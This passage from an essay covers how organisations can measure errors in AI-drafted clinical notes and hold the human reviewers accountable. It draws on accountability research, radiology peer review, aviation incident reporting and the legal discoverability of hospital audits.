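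Injuries are usually too rare and appear too slowly to guide review. If 300 of 10,000 notes have an omission and one in 40 of these omissions injures someone, there are seven or eight injuries. These may appear years later, among patients who were often already ill. Missed X-rays and repeated tests are more frequent and appear sooner, but they measure harm only indirectly, so a clinic could improve its figures by ordering X-rays that nobody needs.

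Other failures become visible only when someone examines thousands of outputs together. One example is the risk score that was slightly too low. For the 500 patients it wrongly placed below the treatment threshold, it would predict 48 heart attacks and about 51 would occur, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the score were too low by the same proportion for all 100,000 patients, it would predict 8,000 heart attacks where 8,500 occurred, and chance would rarely produce a gap of even 200. The hospital could then raise every score slightly, without asking doctors to scrutinise individual scores that look plausible.

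The same approach can reveal which errors get past reviewers. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to look for errors in AI drafts of replies to 1,570 patient messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the drafts they discarded, so clinicians evidently rejected many bad ones. But a few subtle errors were more common in the drafts they used. For example, failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common. Critics of human review would expect this pattern, but the difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 drafts. A hospital would need several thousand used drafts to know whether it was real.

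Operating figures such as the share of drafts accepted unchanged are easier to collect, but they are also easier to misread. Williams points out that a high share means either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient. An organisation can distinguish the two by planting errors in drafts and checking whether reviewers catch them.

### How to judge the reviewers

Once an organisation has these measurements, it has to decide what reviewers should answer for. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research on people who expect to justify their judgements. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. People thought most self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and about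 how they had reached their conclusions, and whose views they did not know. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that people should not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

In a malpractice suit, a doctor has to defend her decision after the harm has occurred, and the person suing has an obvious opinion of it. A hospital can do better by telling reviewers in advance that a respected colleague may ask how they checked any draft, without revealing which errors the colleague cares about most.

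It is less clear whether that colleague should ask about method or results. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) found that most laboratory experiments favour process accountability, in which people answer for how they worked rather than for their results. People held accountable this way searched more thoroughly and judged their own uncertainty better. But participants usually did not know which procedure the evaluator preferred, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees generally do know, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may then follow the approved steps as a ritual and use them to excuse bad results.

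A longer experiment favoured accountability for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method or both. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for method, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for method shared knowledge that helped others more. Volunteers accountable for both forecast more accurately than the method group and shared more helpful knowledge than the accuracy group.

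Forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but people who review AI drafts rarely do unless their work is audited. Even then, one reviewer's results are weak evidence of her skill. If 3% of signed notes have an omission and an audit covers 40 of hers, a reviewer of average skill has a 30% chance of a perfect score. It therefore makes sense to hold individual reviewers accountable for their method and whole departments for their measured error rates. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on AI review. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the drawbacks of accountability, and a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis recommends introducing accountability schemes in controlled, phased trials. A hospital running such a trial could also test reminders at moments of disagreement, which seemed to help physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment.

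### From scores to shared cases

Radiologists have already tried scoring each other's work. In RADPEER, a programme that the American College of Radiology introduced in 2002, a radiologist who reads a patient's new scan also grades a colleague's report on the previous one. Serious disagreements were very rare, which could mean that radiologists seldom make mistakes or that they dislike marking down a colleague whose hospital may see the grade. Bender and colleagues (2012) also found that radiologists often disagreed about which grade an error deserved.

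David Larson and colleagues (2017) proposed replacing the grades with peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches, and the group discusses them without assigning scores. The hospital deals with incompetence through a separate process. Departments that switched have reported that staff submit more useful cases and prefer the new system. These reports are good evidence that staff take part, but not that they miss fewer cancers as a result.

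Peer learning cannot replace random audits, because radiologists choose which cases to submit, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. It also depends on someone noticing the error. Auditors who repeat a task can find omissions in the AI draft, and these would make good material for peer learning meetings.

### Reports and audits in court

People report their own mistakes more readily if the report cannot hurt them. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976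 and removes the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

The system has received more than two million reports, so the protection evidently encourages people to report. Its effect on safety is harder to isolate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Reporting is also voluntary, so the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

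American hospitals have had a comparable arrangement since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They can send analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses. In a 2019 report by federal inspectors, 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later incidents, though this reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than counts of injuries. An earlier federal study found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Those events date from 2008, when the first of these organisations were just starting, but the low reporting rate suggests how much a hospital would miss if it relied on reports alone.

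The Act protects the analysis but not the patient's record, so a plaintiff can still obtain the faulty note. It does not cover law firms or benefits offices. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act does not shield incident reports required by state law. A hospital therefore needs legal advice before it designs an audit. It may be tempted not to audit, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a file showing that 3% of its notes lack a follow-up plan.

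English law protects an audit meant to improve safety even less. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow asked for the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. An NHS trust that measures its omissions to improve patient safety should therefore expect a court to read the results, whereas a report written mainly to defend a claim could stay private. Legal protection for reviewers who follow a set procedure would not change this, because it would not cover the trust's own files.
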